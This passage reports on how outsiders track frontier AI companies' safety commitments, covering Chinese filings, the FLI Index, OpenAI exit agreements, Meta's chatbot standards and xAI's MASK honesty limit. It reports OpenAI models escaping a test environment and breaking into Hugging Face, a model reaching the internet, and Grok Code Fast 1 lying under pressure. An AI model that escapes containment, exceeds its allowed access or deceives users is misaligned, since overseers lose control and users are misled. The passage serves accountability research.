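
Chinese companies also have to give the government information that they don't have to give the public. Under the Interim Measures for generative AI, which took effect in August 2023, a company has to complete a security assessment and file it with regulators before launching a public service. The standard GB/T 45654-2025 describes how to carry out the assessment. It is officially voluntary, but regulators use it to judge whether companies have met their legal duties.

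Other duties begin once a service is running. The Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025) describes two. A company that finds illegal content or misuse of its generative AI service must promptly stop it, correct the problem and inform the authorities. A company that offers deepfake tools must remove illegal or harmful material, keep records and report the incident to the Cyberspace Administration of China (the main internet regulator) and other departments.

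An outsider might learn that a company has registered its service without seeing the assessment behind the registration. Incident reports are even harder to track, because the absence of a public report could mean that nothing happened, that the company reported an incident privately, or that it failed to report one. Labels on AI-generated content are easier to check, because anyone can use a service and see whether its output carries a visible label.

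Breaking these duties carries much stronger penalties than breaking a voluntary promise. Depending on the law, regulators can fine a company up to 50 million yuan or 5% of its turnover, suspend a service, or revoke a licence. A company that publishes no safety work may still be doing some.

Even an excellent regulatory filing is a poor substitute for a safety framework. The Future of Life Institute describes China's incident rules as mainly a system for controlling information, with no direct link to catastrophic risks. It also found no binding national rules that explicitly address the risks of the most advanced models. A company could meet all its reporting duties without setting a threshold for biological or cyber capabilities.

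### How the FLI Index handles the difference

FLI gives its graders a guide to Chinese regulation so that they don't judge Chinese companies entirely by American and European habits of disclosure. The guide sorts the rules into national laws, local laws, voluntary technical standards, drafts and policy guidance, and explains how much force each has. National laws carry penalties, while local AI laws mostly offer incentives such as subsidies and access to computing power. Drafts have no legal force, but companies often prepare for them early.

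The guide describes the relevant rules for each of the Index's six domains. FLI lets the graders decide how much credit a company should get for being subject to them. FLI says it isn't obvious whether companies are more likely to follow their own voluntary promises, which are common in the United States, or draft laws and government standards that aren't yet in force, which are common in China. It also suggests that Chinese companies may make fewer voluntary promises partly because their government expects something different from them.

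The guide is a real improvement, but it contradicts itself about national standards. The section on risk assessment states that no national standard, mandatory or recommended, explicitly covers frontier risks. However, the section on safety frameworks describes a voluntary national standard on risk management that lists weapons of mass destruction and loss of control among its risks. A grader who relied on the first passage could underestimate how much guidance Chinese companies have received.

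Even with this guide, the graders gave all three Chinese companies low marks. FLI found that Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek had published no safety framework. It included the text of the Chinese commitments for reference, and the graders gave the companies a little credit for signing, though one grader dismissed the commitments as generic. FLI adds that the companies' ratings largely reflect the rules they operate under, and that there is little sign of the companies leading on safety themselves.

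The grades vary a lot depending on the evidence behind them:

| Company | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Current harms | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | F | D- | C- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | D- | C- | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F | D- | D- |
| Meta | D+ | C- | D- | D+ |
| xAI | D- | D | F | D |

Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud did worse than Meta and xAI on risk assessment and safety frameworks, where the evidence comes largely from company documents. They did better than both on current harms, where the evidence includes independent tests of models. Current harms also covers privacy, safety incidents and military use, so model behaviour alone doesn't explain the difference. Still, the difference suggests that the quality of a company's published documents is a poor guide to how its models perform on safety tests. DeepSeek did badly on both kinds of evidence.

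The choice of indicators may also put Chinese companies at a disadvantage. Three of the ten indicators for information sharing record whether a company takes part in the G7's reporting scheme, the EU's code of practice or the Seoul commitments. None records whether it signed the Chinese commitments or took part in the July 2025 disclosures. FLI notes that the Chinese companies aren't based in G7 countries. They could still have signed the Seoul commitments, as Z.ai did, so the disadvantage is only partly outside their control.

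### Recent conduct

Chinese developers have taken several safety measures since FLI stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026. Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organisation that also tests models, covers many of them in its English-language newsletter, *AI Safety in China*. It published its annual report on the state of AI safety in China in July 2026, and its regular briefs cover newer developments.

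In September, Concordia AI covered Z.ai's staged release of its GLM-5.3 model. A staged release gives some users access before others, so the developer can look for problems before the model spreads. This is especially useful for a company that releases model weights. But Z.ai has not published a framework for when a model requires a staged release, so outsiders can't judge whether the company followed a safety rule or made a one-off decision, or predict what it will do with the next model.

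In October, Concordia AI reported that ByteDance had a new safety department. ByteDance doesn't appear on any of the five lists, although its cloud business, Volcano Engine, promised in December 2024 to set up specialist safety teams. The department could be a late step towards keeping that promise or an addition to existing teams. It's also unclear whether the promise covers all of ByteDance, because Volcano Engine signed it. To judge the department's importance, an outsider would need to know whether it can delay or stop a release.

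The same brief covered DeepSeek's work on reward hacking, in which an AI agent scores well on a task without doing what its developers wanted. Later that month, Concordia AI covered limits on offensive cyber use of Kimi, a model from the start-up Moonshot AI. Moonshot wasn't among the first seventeen signatories of the Chinese commitments and is missing from all five lists. A tracker that recorded only promises and frameworks would miss these measures, even though an English-language source reports them.

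Chinese policy is changing quickly too. FLI's guide uses version 2.0 of the government-backed AI Safety Governance Framework, but by late September Concordia AI was analysing version 3.0. Earlier that month, Concordia had reported that China's AI regulator was drawing attention to loss of control and biological risks from AI. If these concerns lead to new filing requirements, future filings may cover more of the risks that Western safety frameworks address.

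### Three causes of a low grade

A Chinese company can get a low grade because it has no policy, because it has published its policy or practices only in Chinese, or because the evidence is in a filing that the public can't see. These causes have very different implications for how safe the company is.

The best explanation for Z.ai's low grade on safety frameworks is that it has no published policy. The company answered FLI's 2026 survey, so it could have pointed to a framework in any language, and FLI still found none. Alibaba and DeepSeek didn't answer the survey, so FLI could more easily have missed a document of theirs. Even so, FLI's researchers studied Chinese rules and standards in detail, and a major company's safety framework would have been an obvious thing to look for.

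Language may explain part of the difference in grades between DeepSeek and its Chinese peers. All three companies signed the same commitments and are subject to the same national laws, but DeepSeek received an F for safety frameworks while Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud received a D-. According to FLI, the graders gave Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a little extra credit for their dedicated safety teams. Companies described such teams in the July 2025 disclosures. If DeepSeek's entry described one and the graders didn't see it, DeepSeek may have missed credit that the other two received. A tracker could check this by obtaining the entry and having a Chinese speaker read it. The entry would probably make only a small difference to the grade, since a safety team is a small part of a framework.

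Private filings matter most for incident reporting. Whether or not a grader gives credit for the legal duty to report, a company that reports every incident gets the same credit as one under the same law that reports none. Translation can't solve this. The company or the regulator would have to publish some of the record, such as the number of incidents reported, their general type and how long the company took to respond.

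## What can outsiders learn about policies that companies never publish?

Besides regulatory filings that the public can't see, every large AI company has internal rules that it doesn't normally share with anyone outside the company. Some of these rules affect whether it can keep its public commitments.

### Internal rules that affect commitments

A whistleblowing policy explains how staff can report a problem and how the company will protect them if they do. Employees are often the only people who can notice that a company has broken a promise about testing or security. In its answers to FLI's 2026 survey, OpenAI linked to its published policy. Anthropic publishes its policy for reporting breaches of its safety framework, but describes its broader policy as internal. Meta keeps its policy private but summarises it in its public code of conduct.

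Exit agreements limit what people can say about a company after leaving it. Security rules for model weights set out who can access the weights and how the company guards against theft. A company needs such rules to keep the promises in the White House and Seoul commitments to protect unreleased models.

Safety frameworks describe some of how a company approves releases, but often not who can stop a launch in a dispute. FLI found it unclear which body inside Google DeepMind could halt a deployment without its executives' agreement. Even if a company publishes its procedure, outsiders usually see only that the model was released, and can't tell whether anyone objected.

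Content rules are instructions to staff and contractors about which answers a model should and shouldn't give. Companies publish usage policies, which restrict what customers may do, and some also publish a general description of how their models should behave. The detailed guidelines used in training, with examples of acceptable answers, are more often private.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. People who refused could lose equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left the month before, had refused to sign.

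Trackers had little chance to record any of this. The Seoul Tracker, SaferAI's ratings and the FLI Index didn't exist yet. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a Stanford-led project that scores developers on 100 kinds of disclosure, published an edition that same month, but it had no indicator on whistleblower protection until the next edition, according to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025).

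The agreements could also have misled anyone who used former employees' statements as evidence. If few former employees criticised a company, they might have had few complaints, or they might have promised not to voice them. Because the agreements were secret, outsiders couldn't tell which.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he hadn't known about the threat to equity and that the company had never carried it out. Piper then published company documents with Altman's signature that gave OpenAI broad powers over former employees' equity. Within a week of the first story, OpenAI told former staff that it would not cancel their vested equity. It also removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released former staff from existing clauses, except where both sides had promised not to criticise each other.

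OpenAI's answers to the 2026 survey are consistent with those changes. The company told FLI that it has non-disparagement clauses only in specific cases where the promise is mutual. It also has confidentiality clauses that could limit some public disclosures, with exceptions for reports made inside the company or to regulators. A former employee could therefore be free to report a broken commitment to a regulator but not to a tracker.

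### Meta's chatbot standards

In August 2025, *Meta let chatbots engage in inappropriate conversations with minors, Reuters reports* (Horwitz, 2025) revealed an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". It set out which chatbot answers Meta's staff and contractors should treat as acceptable, including "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. The standards also allowed chatbots to give false medical information and to help users argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people. According to the version carried by Global News, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the rules, as had its chief ethicist.

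The document doesn't show how often Meta's chatbots gave such answers. eWeek's *Meta AI Allowed ‘Romantic or Sensual’ Chats With Children* notes that the standards described acceptable answers as not necessarily ideal or even preferable. The standards marked the limit of what Meta would tolerate. That limit is still important because people training a model have no reason to remove behaviour that the rules allow.

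The Seoul Tracker, METR's list and SaferAI's ratings all covered Meta's safety framework, which deals with risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, not with how a chatbot should talk to a child. The Foundation Model Transparency Index came closer, because one of its indicators is whether a developer discloses what its model may and may not do. Meta had published a list of risk categories for Llama 2, a 2023 model, that included hateful content and unqualified medical advice. Wan and colleagues found no similar disclosure for Llama 4, the 2025 model.

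A reader who had only the Llama 2 list would have expected much stricter rules than the ones Reuters found in the leaked standards. The two documents don't strictly contradict each other, because the list concerned a model that anyone could download, while the standards covered Meta's own chat products two years later.

Some outsiders had noticed a problem without seeing the rules. Common Dreams reported that ParentsTogether Action, a children's rights group, had warned about the chatbot's potential harms to children four months before the leak. The leak revealed that Meta's rules permitted some of this behaviour, so it couldn't be dismissed as a malfunction.

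Meta confirmed that the document was authentic. After Reuters asked about it, the company removed the passages that allowed chatbots to flirt and engage in romantic role-play with children. It called their inclusion an error. Senator Ed Markey found that hard to accept, given how many departments had reportedly approved the document. At the end of August, a Meta spokesperson told TechCrunch that the company was also training its chatbots to avoid romantic conversations with teenagers.

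Outsiders still couldn't read the revised standards. Senator Josh Hawley (2025), in *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids*, demanded every draft and final version by 19 September. He also asked who had approved the standards and how long they had been in effect. If Meta had published them from the start, anyone could have used a change monitor to find out within minutes how long they had been in effect.

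Both companies changed their rules within days of a journalist asking about them or publishing them, so exposure can work. But leaks are a poor way to compare companies. A company with no leaks may have better rules, or its staff may be more loyal or more afraid to leak.

### What the FLI survey brought out

A tracker can also ask companies directly. Five of the nine companies answered FLI's 2026 survey. The published version has 34 questions, one fewer than FLI's own count. Sixteen are about whistleblowing, six about outside testing, three about the internal use of new models and nine about other safety practices. FLI's chair, Max Tegmark, told Axios that companies had shown little or no interest in taking part at first. Not every company has become more willing, since xAI answered the previous survey but not this one.

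Companies that replied didn't necessarily answer everything. Google DeepMind and Z.ai skipped the whistleblowing section by saying that nothing had changed since the previous year. Even so, the answers contain details that a reader of the companies' main safety documents could easily miss or couldn't find at all:

- Google DeepMind made what it called very minor changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro between the final safety tests and the release. It acknowledged that the summary in the model card didn't mention them.
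- Z.ai had not commissioned any independent organisation to test its model for dangerous capabilities before release.
- OpenAI has no written rule requiring it to notify an outside body if tests show that a model exceeds the company's own limit for unacceptable risk.
- Meta was still developing a procedure for staff to report breaches of its safety framework. The reports will go to an internal governance group, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk.

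The first of these matters most for document-based monitoring. A system card reports tests of a particular version of a model, and readers assume it is the version they can use. The changes to Gemini may have been harmless, but an outsider who didn't know about them had no reason to check. Google DeepMind also chose the survey option stating that its documentation described all such changes, but its free-text explanation said the card summary had left them out. Without that explanation, the survey would have given a false impression. FLI also printed the same answer about Gemini in OpenAI's column, apparently by mistake, so a reader has to check which company an answer is about.

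FLI also asked each company how far it had implemented its safety framework. Google DeepMind chose "fully implemented", Anthropic and Meta chose "substantially implemented", and OpenAI chose "implementation in progress". Z.ai confirmed that it had no official framework yet.

These answers are poor evidence for ranking the companies, because one company may call its framework fully implemented when another would call the same amount of work substantial. FLI asked companies that chose "substantially implemented" to say what was missing and when they would finish it, but its published results include no such details from Anthropic or Meta. A tracker could have used those details to check a year later whether the work was done.

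A company can have a good written policy and still act in ways that discourage people from using it. Meta's whistleblowing policy received reasonable scores for quality, but FLI considered that the company's active enforcement of a non-disparagement agreement undermined them.

FLI publishes all the survey responses in full, so it tells companies not to share confidential information. The survey can therefore collect facts that a company is willing to make public but hasn't published, perhaps because nobody asked. It is unlikely to uncover something that a company is determined to hide. In 2023, for example, OpenAI had an agreement that its former employees weren't allowed to mention, and a survey like this would have uncovered it only if OpenAI had chosen to reveal it.

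### Three editions of the Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index gives a better idea of how much it helps to ask companies for information, because its researchers have changed how they collect it. In 2023 they searched public sources themselves. In 2024 they asked companies to report on each of the 100 indicators, and scored only the companies that did. In 2025 they asked again, but wrote the reports themselves for six important companies that hadn't submitted one.

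| Edition | Companies scored | Source of the information | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | Researchers' search of public sources | 37 |
| May 2024 | 14 | Reports from all 14 companies | 58 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Reports from 7 companies; researchers' own reports on 6 | 41 |

The 2023 and 2024 editions are the easiest to compare because they used the same 100 indicators. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) lists 233 pieces of information that companies hadn't made public before, an average of 16.6 per company. These disclosures added 14.2 points to the average score, which would otherwise have been about 44. Other changes may have caused the remaining rise of about 7 points. Six of the companies were new to the index, some of the others had released new models, and companies could point to published information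 that the researchers had missed in 2023.

Some companies disclosed much more than others when asked. AI21 Labs, an Israeli start-up, raised its score by 50 points, and about half its total came from new disclosures. OpenAI made one new disclosure, about detecting AI-generated content, and its score rose by one point. Companies provided the most new information about their use of human workers to create training data, largely because several clarified that they used none. The 233 items show that companies will answer questions, but only some of the answers concern safety rules.

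The fall to 41 in 2025 is much harder to interpret. Wan and colleagues kept only nine indicators unchanged. They added 55 new ones and made several others stricter. They also scored different companies and models, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and xAI for the first time. Because of these changes, the 17-point drop does not measure how much more secretive the industry became.

Some evidence of greater secrecy doesn't depend on the indicators. Fourteen of the 19 companies that the researchers contacted for the 2024 edition submitted reports, compared with seven of 23 in 2025. Some companies also stopped disclosing particular facts. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 described how the company used reviewers and automated systems to detect misuse, and when it would warn, suspend or ban a user. Wan and colleagues found much less about enforcement in the card for o3, a later model.

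In 2025, companies that wrote their own reports averaged about 54 points, while those whose reports the researchers wrote averaged about 25. Part of this difference is probably because companies willing to write a report are more open anyway. To check this, the researchers looked at six indicators that depend on something public, such as open weights or a list of changes to the model. Companies that wrote reports averaged 4.6 of the six, and the others averaged 3.5. That gap is much smaller than the twofold gap in overall scores, which suggests that asking companies for information made a difference, although 13 companies are too few to say how much.

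Asking companies for information seems to help less with policies than with facts about how they build models. For 59% of the indicators on training data, computing power and other inputs, only companies that wrote their own reports scored a point. The figure was 22% for indicators on use and oversight, which include content rules and whistleblower protection. Researchers can often find the policies a company is willing to disclose without asking, because the company wants customers and staff to read them.

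Trackers can also overlook information that is already public. For the six companies without reports, Wan and colleagues searched by hand and with an AI agent built on Anthropic's Claude 4. The agent found additional relevant information for an average of 13 indicators per company, while the human team found information the agent had missed for an average of eight. The agent also returned irrelevant material, so experts had to check its results. A tracker that fails to find a policy should therefore be cautious about saying that the company has no public one.

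### Good and bad reasons for secrecy

Security is the best reason to keep a rule private. A thief could use a full account of how a company protects its model weights to learn which systems to attack and which activity the company doesn't monitor. Publishing detailed content rules can create a similar problem. If a company listed exactly which biological questions its filters block, an attacker could look for useful questions just outside the list.

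Separate facts can also reveal more when combined. Google told Wan and colleagues that it withholds the amount of computing power used in training because competitors could combine that figure with details of the model's design and data to work out its methods. It said the same details could help attackers reverse-engineer its models, and that disclosing sources of training data could make it easier to plant harmful material in those sources.

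Other reasons relate more to the company's own interests. Wan and colleagues suggest that reporting a model's risks could expose a developer to lawsuits, and that copyright cases discourage companies from saying what data they used. Some reasons are too general to assess easily. For 27 of the 100 indicators, Anthropic's report gives the same explanation, that the information is proprietary and the company is protecting its competitive advantages and intellectual property. Google's explanations are more specific, so outsiders can at least dispute them.

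Security is a weak reason for hiding a whistleblowing policy, because a thief would learn little from it and OpenAI and Anthropic have published theirs at least in part. When FLI asked Meta why its policy was private, Meta replied that all staff could read it and that the code of conduct summarised it, but gave no reason for withholding the full text. The secrecy of OpenAI's exit agreements had even less to do with security and mainly protected the company from criticism.

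Content rules are a harder case. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) called it understandable that Meta kept its standards confidential, but frustrating because such documents are among the best descriptions of how a chatbot can be expected to behave. A company could reasonably withhold the examples that would help someone evade its safeguards and still publish its rules on conversations with children.

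### Summaries and confidential review

The simplest compromise between publishing a whole document and publishing nothing is to publish a summary, which can work even for security. Eight of the 13 companies in the 2025 index disclosed enough about how they protect model weights to earn a point. The eight include Anthropic and Google, which cite security as a reason for withholding other information. Wan and colleagues argue that disclosing this much detail does little or no harm to security.

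A summary's weakness is that the company decides what to include. Meta could have summarised its 200 pages of chatbot standards accurately and still left out the passage on children. Summaries are more useful when outsiders choose the questions, as FLI does. A company would find it much harder to answer "What may the chatbot say to a user who claims to be 13?" without mentioning the relevant rule.

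As another compromise, a company can show the document to a trusted reviewer in confidence, which the Seoul commitments encourage. OpenAI told FLI that it had given the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, its unpublished policy on biological content, the design of its monitoring system, and prototypes of its safeguards. The institute could then look for weaknesses more easily, without OpenAI revealing the material to attackers.

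The public benefits less from an outside review if the company controls what the reviewer can say. OpenAI requires outside testers to get its approval before they publish results from pre-release testing, and it has the final say over what goes into its system cards. Google DeepMind also has the final say over its model cards. The company is not always the reason that findings go unpublished. OpenAI says that some evaluators, including government bodies, prefer not to publish their full results.

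OpenAI reviewed a METR report before publication, and METR stated publicly that it had not changed its conclusions or tone as a result. Readers couldn't see what METR had removed, but METR, an outsider, had assured them that the missing material didn't alter the findings. Companies could make confidential review more credible by giving every reviewer the right to make such a statement, or to say that the redactions were misleading.

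For rules that are too sensitive even to summarise, a company could publish a list with each document's title, the people who approved it and the dates of its revisions. Such a list would have answered Hawley's questions about who approved Meta's standards and when. People who run trackers would also have known that the document existed and could have asked about it. The list would not have revealed what Meta's chatbots were allowed to say to children.

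## What do trackers miss when practice changes but the text does not?

Even a complete archive of a company's policies, with every revision dated, would miss changes in practice that leave the wording the same. Between August 2025 and February 2026, critics accused OpenAI of reinterpreting a clause, xAI of ignoring one, and Google of relying on old safety tests for an updated product. In each case, comparing versions of the company's policy would have shown no change. Anthropic's February 2026 policy revision was much easier to spot because the company rewrote the text.

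### OpenAI's rule on misalignment safeguards

The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, the coding model that OpenAI classed as highly capable in cybersecurity, is about one table in the company's safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), last updated on 15 April 2025. For each capability level, one column describes the risk and the next lists the safeguards. At the "High" level for cybersecurity, the safeguards column requires protection against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment", meaning heavy use of the model inside OpenAI. That column has no condition about how long the model can work alone.

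The risk column does include a condition. It describes how a model able to get around OpenAI's monitoring could undermine the company's control of all other risks "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. OpenAI defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction, enough to complete something like a cyberattack. The two sides disagree about whether the condition also applies to the safeguards in the next column.

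OpenAI wrote in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), published on 5 February, that it had "recently realized" the wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require the safeguards only for models with both High cyber capability and long-range autonomy, and that it would make this clearer in future versions.

The framework gives this interpretation some support. A separate table suggests requiring a report on misalignment safeguards when a model has both long-range autonomy and High capability in any tracked area, which might seem unnecessary if High cyber capability were enough by itself. But the report would still matter for models with High capability in biology or AI research, which have no other misalignment requirement at that level. OpenAI could also easily have added a condition about autonomy to the safeguards column, which already contains others such as "for external deployment".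 The critics' interpretation fits the text better.

The April 2025 commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* concluded that High cyber capability would "probably" trigger the misalignment safeguards, and said a close reading gave a confusing result. This supports OpenAI's claim that the text was ambiguous. It also means the company had ten months to fix the wording before relying on the ambiguity.

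The commentary also points out that OpenAI could meet the misalignment standard by showing that a model lacks autonomous capability. OpenAI could therefore have accepted the stricter interpretation and argued that GPT-5.3-Codex met the standard anyway. But its evidence was thin. OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy and used substitutes such as TerminalBench, which tests models on computer tasks. According to the card, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body, also tested the model and saw it still making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours. This doesn't establish long-range autonomy, because OpenAI's definition requires a model to complete an attack without human direction, but it makes the lack of a robust test more worrying.

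For five months, OpenAI had been monitoring the models used inside the company, but the checks happened after a model had acted. OpenAI acknowledged that these checks weren't adequate for a report on safeguards against internal risks.

The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety framework, and therefore California's new AI safety law. Fortune published the company's reply on 10 February (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It said its substitute tests had found no long-range autonomy, and its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, had agreed. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, answered that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before releasing the model.

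OpenAI's argument became harder to make for later models in July 2026, when GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model escaped from an internal test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…* (Nolan, 2026) says the models had reportedly worked independently for days. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, said the models clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the misalignment safeguards were.

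The break-in also raised the question of whether the models had reached "Critical", the level at which OpenAI promises to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Johnston thought they had, on a plain reading of the framework, but saw room for dispute. One way to reach Critical is to find previously unknown security flaws "of all severity levels", and the flaws used in the break-in may not have been severe enough. Under a second test, which doesn't mention severity, a model reaches Critical if it devises and carries out a new attack strategy against a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

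OpenAI didn't answer Fortune's questions about the threshold, but promised a technical report after its review. In August, SecurityWeek reported that GPT-5.6 Sol's highest classification was High. An outsider who reread the framework wouldn't have learned how OpenAI reached that classification.

### xAI's limit on lying

The clause that xAI ignored is much less open to interpretation, because it sets a numerical limit. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), dated 20 August, allows deployment only if a model's dishonesty rate on the MASK test is less than 1 in 2. MASK compares a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer under pressure to lie. Elsewhere, xAI describes MASK as an example of a test it "may use", but the deployment condition is firm and does not exempt coding models.

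Six days later, xAI published a rate of 71.9% in its *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) without mentioning the limit. xAI considered the model low-risk because it was weaker than Grok 4, an earlier xAI model, in areas such as biology and hacking, and because xAI didn't expect many people to use it as a general assistant. The framework makes no exception for either reason. Earlier in the card, xAI said it ran nearly all of Grok 4's safety tests, including MASK, because people could use the new model for general chat.

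xAI could have made a better argument, which is that MASK is a poor test of a coding model. It ran the test without the software that lets the model edit files and run programs, so the result may not show whether the model lies to programmers about its work. But then xAI would have had no measure of honesty for the model's main use. Gallagher argues that the risk of losing control is greater, if anything, when a model takes actions for its users.

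xAI also wrote in the model card that one reason the model lied more often than Grok 4 might be its training to answer any request that didn't show clear intent to do something prohibited. If so, training meant to control a different risk made the model more dishonest.

Outsiders could spot the conflict because xAI had published both numbers. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critical commentary, compared them in a postscript. A change monitor would have detected nothing for another four months, until xAI replaced the document with its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) on 31 December. xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49%, according to Gallagher. That was just within the limit, which allows a model to lie on almost half the questions.

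### Google's Deep Think update

On 12 February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 for problems that need extended reasoning. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google promised in its framework to carry out evaluations whenever an update brought "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

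The Midas Project asked whether Google had published any new risk evaluations. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. Google had published those evaluations three months earlier in its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). When the Midas Project asked again, Google added that its further evaluations had confirmed the model was safe to launch.

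A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on this new model. If that is right, people used an unannounced frontier model for seven days while Google referred them to tests of its predecessor.

If Google did carry out further evaluations, it may have kept its promise, because the quoted clause is about evaluating an update and doesn't mention publishing the results. Outsiders can't check this. If it carried out none, saying that Deep Think ran on an older model would be a weak defence, because the clause depends on how much the update can do, and letting a model reason for longer can improve its performance a lot without retraining. The higher puzzle score was a good reason to test whether the update was more dangerous, though not proof that it was.

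Google's policy stayed the same throughout. Version 3 of its framework dates from September 2025. Version 3.1, cited here as Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), dates from 17 April, two months after the update.

### Grokipedia's stalled edits

Some changes in practice don't involve a written commitment. Grokipedia is an online encyclopedia that xAI launched in October 2025. An AI model writes the articles and is supposed to review corrections that readers suggest. At first, it typically reached a decision in about three minutes. DiResta and Robertson (2026) found in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn't Tell Anyone* that the decisions stopped around 24 April 2026.

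They had noticed suggestions that had been waiting for more than six weeks. To rule out that the model was avoiding sensitive topics, they suggested an uncontroversial correction, that SpaceX had gone public, and it also remained in the queue. They then examined 34,519 pages with 225,496 suggested edits and found 13,002 still waiting and no decision from the previous three months. They also compared archived copies of about 480 articles from before and after 24 April and found no changes to the text.

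The public record had become less reliable too. A live feed of edits had disappeared by early March. After xAI apparently rewrote the encyclopedia in mid-March, the log began to list many accepted edits as rejected. It listed nine of ten early edits to the article on the actress Prunella Scales this way, although the article seemed to include them. DiResta and Robertson could detect this only because other researchers had saved the earlier records. A tracker that relies on a company's own log needs to keep copies of it.

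One frequent contributor wrote that someone he identified as an xAI employee had acknowledged the problem but couldn't give him an update. DiResta and Robertson didn't know whether xAI was preparing a major revision or had abandoned the project. A halt to corrections in an encyclopedia matters much less than a missing safeguard on a frontier model, but it shows how long a company can go without announcing that it has stopped doing something.

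### How outsiders found out

| Case | Date of release or change | What revealed it | When outsiders could see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | OpenAI's note in the system card | 5 February, when OpenAI published the card |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | August 2025 | xAI's published MASK result | 26 August, the date on the model card |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think | 12 February 2026 | A much higher puzzle score, then a new model card | The score at once, the card a week later |
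| Grokipedia | About 24 April 2026 | Suggested edits stuck in a queue | User complaints by mid-June, full analysis on 5 August |

Document-based monitoring can catch cases like OpenAI's and xAI's, but only if someone compares the company's policy with the system card for a particular model. The Midas Project does this for Watchtower, but the method depends on what the company puts in the card. If xAI had left out its MASK result, outsiders would have had to run the test themselves.

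Grokipedia took longer because xAI announced nothing and there was no document to compare. DiResta and Robertson had to test the service by submitting a correction and seeing what happened to it.

### Improvements that a policy comparison misses

Companies can also become more careful without changing their policies. OpenAI, for example, had been monitoring its internal models for five months before it described this in the GPT-5.3-Codex system card. In August 2026, SecurityWeek reported that OpenAI had put strict limits on internal work with Astra, a model with much stronger coding and hacking abilities than its predecessors. The limits included isolated testing, network restrictions and better protection for the model's weights. OpenAI could have introduced these limits without changing its framework.

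OpenAI also paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It described the pause that November in *Managing frontier AI risk*, so anyone relying on that post would have learned about the pause at least a month after it ended.

Companies usually have good reasons to publicise their safety work, so hidden improvements are probably less common than hidden lapses. The most likely exceptions are measures that follow an embarrassing failure, as this pause did, and security measures that a company doesn't want to reveal to attackers.

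Repeating a test can reveal improvements that a company hasn't announced. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) tested whether newer models would still try to persuade people on subjects such as radicalisation and child sexual abuse. OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models had improved and now complied with almost none of the most extreme requests. Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly every request, without any technique to get around its safeguards.

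### Asking the same questions repeatedly

Behavioural audits use this approach systematically. Dai and colleagues' AI Watchman repeatedly queries models about the same social issues, so researchers can use a sudden change in refusals to estimate when a model or its filters changed. They can then check whether the company announced anything at that time.

The audit can't establish why a refusal rate changed. A company might have rewritten its content rules, retrained the model for another purpose or accidentally introduced a fault. Tracking refusals also misses other changes in behaviour, since a model could refuse exactly the same questions as before but answer the rest much less honestly.

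### A statistical test for changed behaviour

Language models often give different answers to the same question, so an auditor needs a way to distinguish a real change from chance variation. *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) presents a test that needs only the access an ordinary customer has. The auditor sends the same prompts to the original model and the current one. A scoring program then rates each answer from 0 to 1, for example on how toxic it is. The test checks whether the two sets of scores differ by more than a tolerance ε that the auditor chooses.

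It works like a series of bets that the models behave differently. The auditor starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and, after each prompt, multiplies it by:

(1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / e^ε

Here b is the original model's score and b′ is the current model's. The function φ is a neural network the auditor trains on earlier answers to pick out differences between the two models. If ε is 0, φ(b) is 0.3 and φ(b′) is 0.1, the stake grows by a factor of 1.2. Seventeen such results in a row would raise it from 1 to about 22. If the models behave the same, no betting strategy makes a profit on average.

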